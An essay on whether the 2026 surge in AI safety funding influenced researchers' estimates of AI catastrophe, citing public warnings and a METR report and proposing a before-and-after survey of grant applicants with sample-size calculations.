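In 2026, AI safety funding and alarm about AI both increased. Coefficient Giving expected to give nearly three times as much for AI safety as it had in 2025. By November, prominent people in the field were issuing their most urgent warnings yet, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo said that AI would probably begin rapidly improving itself in 2027, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

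These statements are mainly about when a catastrophe might happen. Someone who moves the date from 2035 to 2028 hasn't necessarily raised their p(doom), though having less time to prepare would be a reason to raise it.

New evidence also arrived during the surge. On November 5, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, so outsiders can't judge how much alarm the findings justified. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and was among those giving urgent warnings, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

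Coefficient was spending faster partly because experts expected transformative AI sooner, so AI progress could have raised both catastrophe estimates and grants without either affecting the other. Alarm about AI could also have attracted the money, the reverse of what critics claim.

The most informative evidence comes from the people who had the least to gain. Mother Jones found that some previously skeptical observers had partly changed their minds. If they received no safety grants, they can't have been paid to do so by the surge in funding, though worried colleagues or the amount of press coverage may still have influenced them. Christiano's case also fits poorly with a simple financial motive, because a board member gains little by frightening people about his own industry.

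### Following the same people

None of these surveys followed the same people before and after a change in their funding. The Harvard study questioned its audience before and after an event, and a similar design could test whether grants change people's estimates.

Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant of 2026, worth $160 million. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former AI company employees that autumn, and that Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half in them. A critic could say the grant encouraged him to give a high estimate, while a defender could say he got the grant because he had been worried and competent for years. An estimate he gave before applying would be much better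 evidence than either argument.

In the same series, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. People who change employers could provide more evidence. Cotra left Open Philanthropy for METR, and Joe Carlsmith left it for Anthropic. Researchers could compare the estimates such people gave before and after they moved with those of colleagues who stayed.

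Detecting an effect of funding would take a large sample, because estimates vary widely. The standard deviation among AI researchers in 2023 was 23 percentage points. With that much variation, a single survey would need about 920 funded people and 920 similar unfunded ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. Surveying everyone before and after one group was funded would require far fewer people, because most people's second answer would be close to their first. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.9, about 185 people in each group would be enough.

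Coefficient is well placed to arrange such a study. It could have an independent group survey applicants confidentially before it made its decisions and again a year later, without showing the grantmakers anyone's answers. The applicants it nearly funded would make a good comparison group for those it funded, because both would have seen the same progress in AI. If the two groups' answers moved by different amounts, the difference would be hard to attribute to anything but the grant and the work it paid for.
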